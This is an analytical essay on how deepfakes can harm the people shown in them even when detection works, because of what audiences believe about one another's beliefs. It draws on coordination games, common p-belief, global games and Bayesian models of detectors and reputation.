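# Harm from synthetic media that depends on what other people believe

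## What detection does and how a fake can harm without deceiving

Synthetic media, commonly known as deepfakes, are images, audio or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Public concern about them centres on the fear that people will take a fake for the real thing. The person shown in a fake can also lose a job, clients or standing even when the people making the decision know it is fake.

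Correctly detecting a synthetic video does not always prevent it from harming someone. For example, an employer receives a video in which one of the firm's letting agents insults tenants. A technician finds that the video is synthetic, and the employer fully accepts the finding. The employer dismisses the agent anyway, because several clients have seen the video, some may believe it, and the employer would rather lose one agent than several clients.

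### Detection, labels and provenance records

Detection means finding out, by software or human inspection, whether a recording is fake. It addresses only that question. According to *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), a survey from the US standards agency NIST, a detector can look for a mark that the generating tool left on purpose, such as a watermark hidden in the pixels, or for other features that distinguish synthetic files. The second method has to keep adapting because generators improve, and platforms compress and re-encode uploads, which changes these features. Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues (2026), in *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, call the contest an arms race and regard detection as necessary but not always sufficient. Even if everyone had a detector that never erred, some harm might remain, and better detection could not remove it.

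A label is a notice from the publisher or platform that a recording is fake or AI-generated. In the European Union, people who use AI professionally to make deepfakes have had to label them since 2 August 2026. Viewers must be able to see or hear the label without special tools, no later than when they first encounter the content. Companies that build the generators must separately put machine-readable marks in the output, but those marks do not replace a publisher's label. Private use falls outside the law, even when a person posts the deepfake on social media, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A neighbour with a grudge against the letting agent would have no duty under this law to label the video.

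A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, showing the file's origin and edits. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. A camera or editing program records facts about the file, such as when and where it originated and whether AI was used. It then computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the facts and the hash with a private key. A viewer's software can later check the signature and the hash. If both are valid, the file has not changed since it was signed, and the viewer knows whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers.

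The check does not establish whether the picture is true, and C2PA says so explicitly. Records can have gaps, for instance when someone crops an image in a program that does not support the standard, and anyone can remove a record. C2PA's answer to the question of whether people should distrust media without a record begins with "Maybe".

All this information is about the file, but the employer's decision depended on the clients. NIST says that technical methods affect society only through the people and organisations that adopt or interact with them. A correct finding changes what happens to the person in a fake only if it reaches someone who believes it and whose upcoming decision depends on whether the recording is genuine. In the letting agent's case, the decision did not depend on that.

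### Beliefs about events and beliefs about beliefs

A first-order belief is a belief about the event itself, such as a client's belief that the agent really insulted the tenants, or a woman's belief that the bakery closes at six. A higher-order belief is a belief about what other people believe, or about what they think others believe. If the woman's husband knows that the bakery closes at five, he will call her before she sets out only because he also knows that she thinks it closes at six.

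Beliefs about what other people believe quickly become layered in ordinary life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a waiter who spills gravy on a guest's silk gown. The waiter knows that he is at fault, and her glare shows him that she knows it too. He still says it was his fault, because he wants her to know that he knows.

A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In the encyclopedia's classroom example, the students have mutual knowledge that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. Then one student says aloud that the instructor told her he would be late again. Nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but the fact is now common knowledge, and the students can act on it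 together. People don't think through an endless series of such thoughts, so theorists have proposed weaker versions, such as common p-belief, in which people need only believe each level with probability at least p. In *Deepfakes, Public Announcements, and Political Mobilization*, the philosopher Hyska expects that arguments about deepfakes would still hold if a weaker version replaced common knowledge.

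A public correction tells people that a recording is fake and, like the student's remark, is made so that each recipient knows the others received it. If the letting firm writes to each client separately, and no client can tell that the others got a letter, the result is at best mutual knowledge. Making the same statement at a meeting of all the clients can produce common knowledge.

Reputation is what an audience believes about a person or firm and uses when deciding how to deal with them. If neighbours believe a plumber overcharges, they call someone else, and the plumber loses work whether or not the belief is true. A person can act to protect a reputation without sharing any of the beliefs that make it up, because other people hold those beliefs.

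### Four routes to harm

*Deep Fakes* (2019), an early legal survey by Chesney and Citron, divides the harms into those suffered by individuals and groups and those suffered by society more broadly. Dividing them by what the audience believes makes it easier to see where detection helps.

The most familiar way a fake causes harm is by deceiving its audience, who take it for real and act on it. In March 2022 a deepfake circulated in Ukraine in which President Volodymyr Zelenskyy appeared to tell Ukrainian troops to stand down, and a soldier who obeyed would have acted on a false first-order belief. A perfect detector would prevent this harm if the soldier received its verdict before acting and trusted it. The verdict may come too late, because thoroughly authenticating a recording takes more resources than generating a fake, as Gazis and colleagues observe. Some deception would also remain,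 because a person can mislead with genuine footage taken out of context, which the detector would correctly classify as genuine.

European labelling policy aims mainly at this route. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) states that the purpose is to help people recognise AI content and so reduce the risk of deception and manipulation. The legal definition of a deepfake likewise covers only content that would falsely appear authentic or truthful. A publisher may consider what the intended audience expects when judging this. An obvious spoof may fall outside the definition.

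Some fakes influence people who accept that they are fake. In *Video on demand*, the philosopher Keith Raymond Harris (2021) argues that a viewer who does not believe a video may still come to associate the person in it with what it shows. He says this can happen with a realistic fake from a source the viewer distrusts, and perhaps with an unrealistic one too. His examples include a transparently edited video of Joe Biden that Donald Trump shared before the 2020 US election. The video was not strictly a deepfake, and Harris thinks it was not harmless just because the editing was obvious. Much sexual deepfake material also belongs in this category, since its makers need not intend anyone to take it for real. Psychologists study a related effect, continued influence, in which information still shapes a person's judgement after someone has told them it is false.

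A perfect detector would do almost nothing to prevent harm when viewers already know that a video is fake. At most, it could help a platform find such videos and prevent the harm by removing them before people watch.

The dismissed letting agent suffered harm by anticipated belief: a decision-maker who is not deceived acts on what others may believe. A little arithmetic shows how small the expected deception can be. Let *v* be what the agent is worth to the firm, *L* the loss if clients leave over the video, and *q* the probability that the employer assigns to their leaving. On money alone, dismissal pays when

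*qL* > *v*, that is, when *q* > *v*/*L*.

Suppose that the agent is worth $40,000 and the clients $500,000. The employer then gains by dismissing as soon as *q* exceeds 8 per cent. An employer who is nine-tenths sure that the clients will stay still has a reason to dismiss. Whether the video is genuine appears nowhere in the inequality. It can matter only through *q*, and *q* depends on the clients. (The sum leaves out the cost of a legal claim for unfair dismissal, and the employer's conscience. Both favour keeping the agent.)

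A perfect detector therefore changes nothing if only the employer has it, but it might change a good deal if the clients have it, depending on why the employer expects trouble. If some clients believe the video, the harm still depends on ordinary deception, but of the clients rather than the employer. Showing those clients the result will help, as long as the employer learns that they have accepted it. If no client believes the video and the employer merely assumes that they do, the clients don't need a detector, and the employer needs to know what they think. The clients may also be in the employer's position, each knowing that the video is fake but worrying about their own customers. In that case, a private message to every client might change nothing. A public correction has a better chance because it affects what each client expects of the others.

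The pressure can also come from what others know about the decision-maker. Hyska gives the example of a resident who knows that his friend, the mayor, has stolen public money. Acting against the mayor brings the resident 0. Doing nothing gains him 1 if nobody else knows that he knows, but loses him 1 if his neighbours do, because he then looks like a crony. His best choice therefore depends on whether they know that he knows. An employer is in a similar position once clients know that the employer has seen the video, since they may take inaction for approval.

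Finally, the possibility of fakes can make real recordings less convincing. Hyska recalls that in 2018 some people took a genuine video of Gabon's leader, Ali Bongo, for a deepfake covering up his death, and that this suspicion led to an attempted coup. A guilty person can exploit the same doubt by calling a real recording fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Imperfect detectors can add to the damage, as when software wrongly classed images of alleged atrocities as AI-generated during the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

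Hyska also argues that doubt can do harm even when every viewer knows the recording is genuine. In the imaginary town of Corruptionville, residents trust the mayor and nobody else, and all of them know this about one another. One night the mayor steals public money. Every resident sees the theft through a window, and each thinks nobody else did. The next day a resident named Betty plays her phone recording of it at a town meeting. If the residents have never heard of deepfakes, the video turns mutual knowledge into common knowledge, because people accept a video even from someone they distrust.

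Suppose that the mayor has been circulating deepfakes anonymously for some time, and that the residents know their neighbours are wary of video. Each resident watched the theft, so each still recognises Betty's recording as true. But each has reason to think that the neighbours will dismiss it, and that they expect everyone else to dismiss it too, so no common knowledge forms. To create it, many residents would have to risk speaking up, whereas before, one was enough.

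A perfect detector would help more against this route to harm than the usual focus on fakes suggests, because it would also confirm that genuine recordings are genuine. But in Corruptionville, a detector that each resident consulted in private would add nothing to what they saw from their windows. Residents would need to know that the others had also consulted the detector and trusted it.

Philosophers disagree about how serious this route is. Harris argues that a video's force has always come partly from its source, so footage from people who would not share a fake keeps its value. Habgood-Coote's *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* (2023) finds the threat much less concerning given the social norms that govern recordings, and cites the long history of photographic manipulation as a precedent. Hyska replies that both concede the main point, that video would come to depend on trust.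 For a video to create common knowledge, the trust would itself have to be common knowledge, which is a demanding condition for a mass audience of strangers. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. How much value real recordings lose depends on how widely people share trusted sources and know that they share them, which thought experiments cannot settle.

### Wrongs that need no false belief

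Some objections to deepfakes do not depend on anyone's beliefs. Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Deepfakes at Face Value*, discusses a case from the philosopher Carl Öhman in which a man uses a woman's public photographs to make a pornographic deepfake of her, under conditions that guarantee nobody else, including her, will ever learn of it. Her reputation, career and peace of mind are therefore safe. Kirkpatrick holds that the man still wrongs her, because people have an interest in deciding who may use their face and voice to generate performances. Kirkpatrick compares him to a creditor who forges the debtor's signature on a cheque for exactly the sum owed, which is wrong even though the amount is correct. On this view, a disclaimer does not remove the wrong, just as admitting to a forgery does not make it permissible.

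The philosophers Story and Jenkins find it far from obvious that someone who makes such material and keeps it private does anything inherently wrong, and Kirkpatrick concedes a stalemate with readers who agree with them. There is much less to dispute once the maker distributes the material, and more objections arise that have little to do with deceit. *Deepfakes, Deep Harms* (Rini and Cohen, 2022) examines the objectification in videos that combine parts of different women into one pliable figure who cannot consent to anything. A detector that labels such a video fake does not answer this objection, because the fabrication is what the person objects to.

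### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers can use a formal model to prove that a harm follows from stated assumptions, for instance that an informed employer will dismiss an innocent agent, but not to find out how often those assumptions hold. Experiments are the best way to test whether a label changes what viewers think, because researchers randomly choose who sees it, but participants seldom have a job or a client at stake. Surveys can directly measure anticipated belief, meaning what people expect others to believe, and compare it with what those others report believing. However, people's answers may differ from what they would do.

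In a market episode, people act with their own money, and price records show when they reacted, to the minute. But it is unclear from a falling price whether the sellers believed the fake or expected others to. People who have appeared in sexual deepfakes can describe which consequences followed and who brought them about. Those who come forward may not be typical, so their accounts are a poor guide to how common those consequences are. Court decisions can settle whether the law requires that someone believed a fake before the person in it can recover damages, but a judge can answer that without finding out why the audience reacted as it did. Platform records can show how many fakes a company found, labelled or removed, and how fast, but not how an employer responded. A single case documented from the first upload to the consequences for the person on the recording can therefore be worth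 more than its sample size suggests.

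## Models of what people believe about each other's beliefs

### An employer who misjudges the clients

In a simple example, a letting firm has 100 clients, each worth $10,000. Replacing an employee who appears in a fake video would cost $150,000, as much as losing 15 clients. If the firm considers only money, it will dismiss the employee when it expects more than 15 per cent of its clients to leave otherwise.

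Suppose that 60 per cent of the clients believe the video at first, and that only believers leave. Keeping the employee would cost the firm 600. The firm then has the video examined and tells every client that it was found to be fake, and the share of believers falls to 5 per cent. Keeping the employee would now cost 50, compared with 150 for dismissing them. But the firm cannot observe what clients believe. It has heard from the angriest of them and still expects 20 per cent to leave, at a cost of 200, so it dismisses the employee.

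Detection worked very well here, but even if a perfect detector had led the last five believers to change their minds, the job would not be saved unless the employer's forecast also fell. The employer lacks information about its clients. Suppose its forecast of 20 per cent averages two equally likely cases, one in which 5 per cent leave and one in which 35 per cent do. If it asks the clients first, it keeps the employee in the first case and loses 50, and dismisses the employee in the second and loses 150. Its average loss is 100, compared with 150 if it dismisses without asking. Finding out is therefore worth up to 50, far more than an afternoon of telephone calls costs.

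The employer would have to ask clients whether they intend to stay, though, because asking whether they believe the video could be misleading. The employer's forecast could be correct even if only 5 per cent believe the video. Another 15 per cent might know that it is fake and still leave because of what they expect from one another.

### Corruptionville, level by level

Hyska's imaginary town is useful for studying such expectations because every resident saw the mayor steal and thinks nobody else did. The table shows how one resident, here called Anna, reasons about what her neighbour Ben believes after Betty plays her recording at the town meeting.

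| Question | Nobody has heard of deepfakes | Everyone is wary of deepfakes, and this is common knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Does Anna believe that the mayor stole? | Yes, she saw it. | Yes, she saw it. |
| Does Anna think that Ben believes it? | Yes. He has watched the video, and people accept a video even from someone they distrust. | No. Ben distrusts Betty, trusts the mayor and knows that videos can be fake. |
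| Does Anna think that Ben thinks she believes it? | Yes. Ben saw her watching and reasons as she does. | No. Ben has the same grounds for thinking that she dismissed it. |

The answers at every higher level match those in the last row, so the recording creates common knowledge in the first town but does not get past the first level in the second. Hyska's explanation is that video used to give viewers something close to seeing for themselves, so it did not matter if they distrusted the person showing it. Once fakes are common, showing a video becomes more like vouching for what happened, and people in this town do not trust Betty.

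In the second town, Anna recognises the recording as genuine, so she learns that Betty saw the theft. But Betty cannot tell whether anyone believed her, and Anna learns nothing about the rest of the town.

The higher levels matter because people act on them. Hyska describes a resident who wants to hold the mayor to account. She gains 1 by acting if the others know about the theft, loses 1 by acting if they do not, and gets 0 if she does nothing. If she thinks they know with probability *q*, her expected gain from acting is *q* − (1 − *q*), so she acts only when *q* is above one half. She needs a second-order belief to act. The mayor's friend, who acts only to avoid looking like a crony, needs a third-order belief, because he must think that the others know that he knows. Hyska adds that it is easy to construct residents who need a fourth- or fifth-order belief. Common knowledge includes every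 level, so it can lead all of these people to act at once.

Hyska's real-life evidence is suggestive. An estimated 15 to 26 million Americans joined the protests that followed George Floyd's murder by Minneapolis police in 2020. Black communities had long known about police violence, so learning that it existed cannot explain why videos of it brought them into the streets, but learning that everyone else had now seen it might. Hyska concedes that nobody can really separate the effect of the Floyd video from that of the news reports, and that the #MeToo movement spread mostly through women's verbal testimony. Video is therefore only one way of creating common knowledge.

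### Two clients who both know the video is fake

In Corruptionville, people fail to act together on an accusation they know is true, while the letting firm's clients may fail to stand together against one they know is false.

Suppose that the firm has only two clients. A client who leaves gets 0. If both stay, each gets 1, because the firm does good work. A client who stays alone gets −19, because the whole town then talks about the one landlord who stood by the person in the video. If a client thinks the other will stay with probability *p*, staying pays on average

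*p* − 19(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 19,

which is at least 0 only when *p* is at least 19/20.

Now suppose that each client privately learns, with probability 0.9 and independently of the other, that the video is fake. A client who does not learn this leaves. An informed client can be at most 90 per cent sure that the other will stay, because there is a 10 per cent chance that the other is uninformed. The expected payoff from staying is therefore at most 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so the informed client leaves too. Both clients always leave, even though there is an 81 per cent chance that both know the video is fake.

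Private detection can help in this game if it reaches enough clients. If each client learned the truth with probability 0.96, an informed client who expected an informed partner to stay would gain 0.2 on average by staying. The firm could also change the payoffs. If it cut the loss from staying alone from 19 to 4, perhaps by promising to compensate any client who lost business over the affair, the threshold would fall from 95 to 80 per cent, and detection that reached nine clients in ten would be enough. Without such a change, improving private detection from 60 to 90 per cent would not help the agent, but improving it to 96 per cent could.

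### The email game

An informed client might try to reassure the other by writing that the video is fake and asking for a reply. Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) shows that this kind of exchange can fail badly. In the paper, two players must coordinate, but only one of them learns which of two games they are playing. Even if the players reach many levels of knowing that the other knows, their situation remains very different from common knowledge.

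Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) analyses a version in which two generals want to attack together but can communicate only by unreliable messenger. The argument applies directly to the clients. Suppose the video is genuine with probability 0.2, in which case staying always costs 19. Only the first client finds out whether it is genuine. If it is fake, her computer emails the second client, whose computer confirms receipt. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost, so an exchange averages about a hundred messages.

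If the second client has received no email, he leaves. Either the video is genuine (probability 0.2) or it is fake and the first email got lost (0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008), so he is 96 per cent sure that it is genuine.

A first client who knows that the video is fake but has had no confirmation also leaves. Either her email got lost (probability 0.01), or it arrived and the reply got lost (probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, so she puts the chance that the second client received nothing, in which case he leaves, at just over one half. Her expected payoff from staying is at most about 0.4975 − 0.5025 × 19, or roughly −9.

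If the second client received her email and sent a confirmation but heard nothing more, he faces the same odds that his confirmation got lost. If it did, she is in the position just described and will leave, so he leaves too. The same argument applies however many confirmations they exchange. Even after fifty, both clients leave, although both know that the video is fake and each knows that the other knows, through dozens of levels.

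The clients can coordinate if their computers stop sending confirmations. Suppose the first client sends one email and neither computer replies. She is 99 per cent sure that it arrived, so if a client who receives the email stays, her expected payoff from staying is 0.99 − 0.01 × 19 = 0.8. If the second client receives the email, he knows that she knows and expects her to stay. Staying together is now an equilibrium, meaning that neither client would do better by changing course alone. With these payoffs, the single email works as long as its chance of getting lost is below 1 in 20. Replies cause trouble because each client comes to expect one, so whoever sent the last message has a reason for doubt when no reply arrives.

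### Common p-belief

The game theorists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet supplied the measure that tells these cases apart, common p-belief, in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (1989). Like common knowledge, it has endless levels, but people need only believe each one with probability at least *p*. Kajii and Morris (1997), in *Common p-Belief*, explain that Monderer and Samet proved that one check can replace this endless list. The check uses a p-evident event, which is an event that everyone believes has happened, with probability at least *p*, whenever it happens. A fact is common p-belief if a p-evident event has occurred that makes everyone believe the fact with probability at least *p*.

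The single email passes this check. Whenever the email is sent and arrives, the second client is certain that this has happened and the first is 99 per cent sure, so it is common 0.99-belief that the video is fake. With private detection, when both clients are informed, each is only 90 per cent sure that both are, so they have common 0.9-belief but need 0.95. In the endless exchange of emails, no event passes the check at any *p* of one half or more.

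Oyama's lecture slides *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (2015) connect this measure to what people do in a game with two choices, one safe and one that pays only if everyone makes it. A plan for when to take the risky choice is an equilibrium exactly when the event "everyone takes it" is p-evident, with *p* set by the payoffs, and the plan never calls for the risky choice when the circumstances rule it out. For the two clients, *p* is 19/20.

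Iterated p-belief is weaker than common p-belief. The fact that a video is fake is iterated p-belief between two clients if the first believes it with probability at least *p*, believes with at least that probability that the second does, and so on through every level, and the same holds for the second client. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris, 1999) gives examples in which a fact is almost always iterated p-belief at a *p* close to 1 but is never common belief at any level above one half. This can happen because common p-belief requires confidence in several things jointly, and a person can be 95 per cent sure of each of two things without being 95 per cent sure of both. Researchers who survey people about one level of belief at a time could therefore overestimate how ready a group is to act together.

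A high prior probability that a fact is true does not help either. Even if the clients began 99.9 per cent sure that the video was fake, both would still always leave when the email was reliable enough. Morris and Shin show that the result changes if a client who leaves alone loses as much as one who stays alone. The clients' threshold would then drop from 19/20 to 19/39, just under one half. Under any system of communication, there would be an equilibrium in which both clients stay with probability at least 1 − 20*d*, where *d* is the probability that the video is genuine. If *d* were 1 per cent, they would both stay with probability at least 80 per cent. A joint contract that penalises whichever client leaves first would have this effect, though it is hard to see why clients would sign one for the firm's benefit.

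### Public correction

Now suppose the firm proves to both clients, in the same room, that the video is fake. Each sees the other learn this, so neither has to allow for a one-in-ten chance that the other does not know. If a client expects the other to stay, she gets 1 by staying and 0 by leaving, so both staying is an equilibrium. In this example, an informed client learns the same thing about the video from private detection as from public correction, but only public correction shows her that the other client knows it too.

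However, leaving together is still an equilibrium. A client who expects the other to leave gets −19 by staying, even though everyone knows the video is fake. A public correction makes it reasonable for the clients to stay but doesn't guarantee that they will. The firm may also need to give them reason to expect each other to stay, for example by asking at the meeting who intends to renew.

A correction can also be announced publicly without becoming common knowledge. *Faulty Communication*, an article on variations of Rubinstein's game, extends the game's coordination failure to more than two players who meet publicly but never all together. A firm that briefs its clients in three separate groups could have this problem, since nobody in the first group sees how the third responds.

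Morris and Shin also show that delay can be enough to prevent coordination, even when every message arrives. The two clients would face this problem if both had suspended their business with the firm and each wanted to return only once the other had. A message saying that it is safe takes either no time or a short, fixed time to arrive, with equal probability, and the clients have no shared clock. The client who sent it wants to wait slightly longer than the second plans to wait, while the second wants to wait as long as the first. No pair of plans satisfies both, so neither ever returns. A correction that reaches people at different times over several days can run into the same problem, although real clients can telephone each other and agree on a date.

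Whether people can coordinate also depends on the shape of the network through which they share evidence. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) models people who each need to coordinate only with their neighbours in a network. Before choosing, each person sees the private evidence of everyone within a certain distance, and as that distance grows, everyone becomes almost certain of the truth. People on a line still all play safe if the risky choice demands enough confidence, while people on a two-dimensional grid can coordinate. However far two neighbours on a line look, each sees one piece of evidence that the other does not, and the doubt about that piece never shrinks and passes along the line. On a grid, each sees many pieces that the neighbour lacks, and a large batch is predictable overall even if no single piece is. Clients who pass news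 along a chain may therefore coordinate less well than a well-connected group who compare notes.

In all these games people choose between two actions, but clients can also cut their orders by a tenth or a half. Morris and Shin find that coordination is harder when people choose from a continuous range. In their example, two friends choose where to meet along a street, with an open-air bar at one end for dry days and a restaurant at the other for wet ones. One sees the weather and the other has a very accurate forecast. On a dry day the first friend moves slightly towards the restaurant, in case the forecast was wrong. The second allows for that and moves too, and these adjustments build up until the only stable plan is to meet at the same spot in all weathers. By analogy, clients who cared only about matching one another would ignore a correction that was not common knowledge. The result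 depends on the friends caring only about being near each other. A client with her own view of what the firm's work is worth would still respond to the correction, though less than if she were deciding alone.

### Which equilibrium people choose

A public correction leaves the clients with two equilibria. To study which equilibrium players reach in such games, Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme dropped the assumption that players know the payoffs exactly. In their "global game", chance draws the payoffs from a range of possibilities, and each player sees them with a small private error.

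The clients' game fits this design. Suppose a client gets *θ* if both stay, *θ* − 20 if only she stays, and 0 if she leaves. The original game is the case *θ* = 1. Whatever the other client does, she should leave if *θ* is below 0 and stay if it is above 20. If *θ* is between 0 and 20 and both clients know it exactly, staying together and leaving together are both equilibria.

Now suppose that each client has a slightly inaccurate private estimate of *θ* and began with no idea of its value. A client whose estimate is exactly 0 thinks there is about a 50% chance that the other's estimate is lower and that the other will therefore leave. Her expected payoff from staying is then at most the average of *θ* and *θ* − 20, which is *θ* − 10, or −10. She leaves, and so would a client whose estimate was slightly above 0. This raises the boundary below which everyone leaves, and repeating the reasoning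 raises it further until it reaches 10, where *θ* − 10 is 0. Reasoning down from 20 also leads to 10. The clients therefore leave whenever *θ* is clearly below 10, even at *θ* = 1, where both are almost certain that they would gain by staying together.

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, proved the general result for games with two players and two choices. As the errors shrink towards zero, the players have to choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game like this one, that means the choice with the higher expected payoff when the other player is equally likely to make either choice. Here that choice is leaving, which has an expected payoff of 0, compared with −9 for staying.

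Morris and Shin, in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, obtained a similar result for speculators deciding whether to attack a currency. There are several equilibria when the state of the economy is common knowledge, but only one when each speculator's information contains a little noise. Grafenhofer and Kuhle (2021), in *Observing Actions in Global Games*, set out a simple version in which an attack costs *c*, pays 1 if it succeeds, and succeeds if the share of people attacking exceeds the strength of the target. The target falls whenever its strength is below 1 − *c*. If leaving the letting firm cost a client 0.3 and gained her 1 when the firm collapsed, the firm would collapse even if it could survive losing just under 70 per cent of its clients. The formula does not include the accuracy of people's private information, so in this model giving every client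 a better detector would not change the threshold.

The single equilibrium depends on people having only private information. Grafenhofer and Kuhle show that several equilibria return if people can observe one another's behaviour closely enough, as when depositors see the queue outside a bank. In their simplest case, this happens once the standard error of each person's observation is below about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is the whole crowd. *Observing Actions in Bayesian Games* (Grafenhofer and Kuhle, 2019) reports, in its review of earlier work, that public information can have the same effect. This supports the case for public correction, since the clients are sure to leave if they have only private information but may stay together if they also have good public information. But departures can be public too, and seeing others leave can set off a rush.

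### Limits of the models

Few people reason through fifty levels of belief, and many economists think the email game illustrates this. Someone who follows the argument for only three steps has reasons to leave if the exchange stops early, but not if it runs to forty messages. So a friendly exchange of emails probably does reassure people in practice. Limited reasoning also weakens the global games result. Each step moves the boundary by at most the largest possible gap between the two clients' estimates, so getting from 0 to 1 takes more steps when the estimates are more accurate.

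The first two examples hold despite this objection. The employer only has to guess how many clients will leave. An informed client in the two-client game only has to notice that the other may not have heard, and that being the only one left would make them much worse off. That reasoning is enough for the employer to dismiss the agent and for the client to leave the firm.

A second difficulty is that a public correction repeats the accusation. Suppose that, in the example of the firm with 100 clients, 60 per cent of those who see the video believe it. The firm sends a correction to everyone, after which 5 per cent of all clients believe the video, including some who first heard of it from the correction. The number of believers falls from 30 to 5 if 50 clients had seen the video, but rises from an average of 4.8 to 5 if only 8 had. The correction also tells each client that all the others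 have heard the accusation, which may give them a reason to worry about what the others think. Telling only the people who have seen a fake is safer when they are few, but it protects little secrecy when most people have seen it and suspect that the others have too.

Finally, people must believe the correction. The clients know that the firm has an interest in calling the video fake. Suppose that both clients attend the meeting, but each accepts the firm's word with probability only 0.9, independently of the other. For a client who accepts it, the calculation is the same as before, 0.9 − 0.1 × 19 = −1, so that client leaves. Each client knows that the other heard the correction, but not whether the other believed it. An independent examiner whom both clients trust, and whom each knows the other trusts, could help the agent more than a more accurate detector run by the firm.

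Hyska makes the same point about Corruptionville, whose residents live in pluralistic ignorance, in which each person thinks they are alone in believing something that everyone believes. In Hans Christian Andersen's story, a child ends such a state by saying aloud that the emperor has no clothes. Hyska cites the logician Jens Ulrik Hansen to add that a single announcement can do this only if people trust its source.

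### Hyska's remedies

Hyska thinks the problem has solutions and looks first for something that could take over the role video used to play. One suggestion is to use a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, to keep a picture's origin attached to it as it moves between platforms. People could then at least check whether it came from a source they trust. Another, which Hyska takes from Chesney and Citron, is to record people's locations in the same way, so that someone shown misbehaving in a deepfake could prove they were somewhere else. Hyska says these ideas would not solve every problem but show that the problems are solvable in principle.

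The first idea would help where people already share trusted sources. It would not help Betty, whose neighbours would learn for certain that the video came from someone they distrust. The second idea would give the letting agent an alibi only if the fake was set somewhere the agent had not been. If the fake showed the agent insulting tenants in the firm's office on a working day, the location record would seem to support it. People would also have to let someone log their movements constantly in case a deepfake appeared.

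Hyska's other way out is for people to speak up one after another, which needs no new technology. In a town without trust, one person speaking up is not enough, but several might be. Each person who says openly that they saw the theft makes it a little less risky for the next person to do so, and the disclosures can build up until everyone knows that everyone knows. The letting firm's clients could do the same by publicly saying, one by one, that they are staying. The first to speak takes the greatest risk of standing alone, so the firm would do well to begin with a client who would lose little by it.

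## Models of reputation and of how audiences read a missing label or lawsuit

In the coordination games, each of the letting firm's clients either knew that the video was fake or did not. Real clients mostly have some degree of suspicion, and a detector can change how suspicious they are even of the videos it lets through. The simplest model of reputation represents an audience's opinion of a person as one number, the probability the audience assigns to the person's guilt. When a video appears, the model updates that number with Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

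### How much a video proves

Suppose that 5 per cent of letting agents insult their tenants. Someone films a guilty agent doing so with probability 0.2, and someone makes a fake of any agent, guilty or innocent, with probability 0.02. No agent appears in more than one video. Let *g* be the prior probability of guilt, *r* the probability of a real recording of a guilty agent, and *f* the probability of a fake. After a video appears, the audience's belief that the agent is guilty is

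*g*(*r* + *f*) / [*g*(*r* + *f*) + (1 − *g*)*f*].

The numerator is the probability that an agent is guilty and appears in a video. The denominator adds the probability that an agent is innocent and appears in one. With these numbers the belief is 0.011 / (0.011 + 0.019), or 37 per cent. Nearly two in three videos are fake, even though forgers target only one agent in fifty, because innocent agents far outnumber guilty ones.

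In the next case, the audience has a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes and never flags a real recording. The table covers 10,000 agents, of whom 500 are guilty.

| Evidence | Guilty agents | Innocent agents | Belief in guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A video, no detector | 110 | 190 | 37% |
| A video that the detector flags | 9 | 171 | 5% |
| A video that the detector does not flag | 101 | 19 | 84% |

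When a video is flagged as fake, the audience's belief that its target is guilty returns to exactly 5 per cent. Forgers in this example pick guilty and innocent agents at the same rate, so a fake gives no information about its target. An unflagged video becomes far more damaging than any video was before the detector was introduced, because the audience knows that the detector catches most fakes.

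The detector's effect on the 190 innocent agents shown in fakes depends on how suspicious employers must be before they dismiss someone. If employers dismiss anyone they think is more than 50 per cent likely to be guilty, none of the 190 lose their jobs without the detector, and 19 (10 per cent) lose them with it. If the threshold is 30 per cent, all 190 lose their jobs without the detector, and the same 19 lose them with it. The detector hurts innocent targets when the threshold is between 37 and 84 per cent, helps them when it is between 5 and 37 per cent, and makes no difference to them above 84 per cent.

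The damage comes entirely from the threshold, because an agent either keeps the job or loses it. The detector lowers the average belief in the guilt of a faked innocent agent from 37 to 13 per cent. More generally, better evidence can never raise the average suspicion that a Bayesian audience attaches to innocent people as a whole. If harm grew in proportion to suspicion, as it might for a plumber who loses one customer at a time, this detector would help the innocent.

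Employers benefit from the detector even at the 50 per cent threshold. Before, they had too little evidence to dismiss anybody, and now they can dismiss 101 guilty agents along with 19 innocent ones. The innocent agents, whom general scepticism used to protect, are worse off.

### The most dangerous detector is a mediocre one

If the detector catches a share *d* of fakes, the same formula with *f*(1 − *d*) in place of *f* gives the belief after an unflagged video. Varying *d* shows how the harm to innocent targets depends on the detector's quality.

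| Share of fakes caught | Belief after an unflagged video | Faked innocents dismissed, 50% threshold | Faked innocents dismissed, 30% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | none | 100% |
| 40% | 48% | none | 60% |
| 50% | 53% | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 84% | 10% | 10% |
| 99% | 98% | 1% | 1% |

At the 30 per cent threshold, every improvement in the detector reduces the number of innocent people who lose their jobs because of fakes. At the 50 per cent threshold, none of them lose their jobs until the detector catches about 44 per cent of fakes. Employers then begin to trust whatever it lets through, and more than half of the innocent people targeted by fakes lose their jobs at once. Further improvements reduce that number, but it doesn't return to zero until the detector is perfect.

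Checking only some uploads has the same effect as using a poor detector. If a platform runs a detector that catches 90 per cent of fakes on half of its uploads, without saying which half, it catches 45 per cent of fakes overall, just enough to change the employers' decision. Labelling rules raise a similar problem, because a viewer who forgets that the European duty to label exempts private users will believe an unlabelled video too readily.

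A client who saw the video but never heard about the flag keeps an estimate of 37 per cent, and an employer with nervous clients may consider that high enough to act on.

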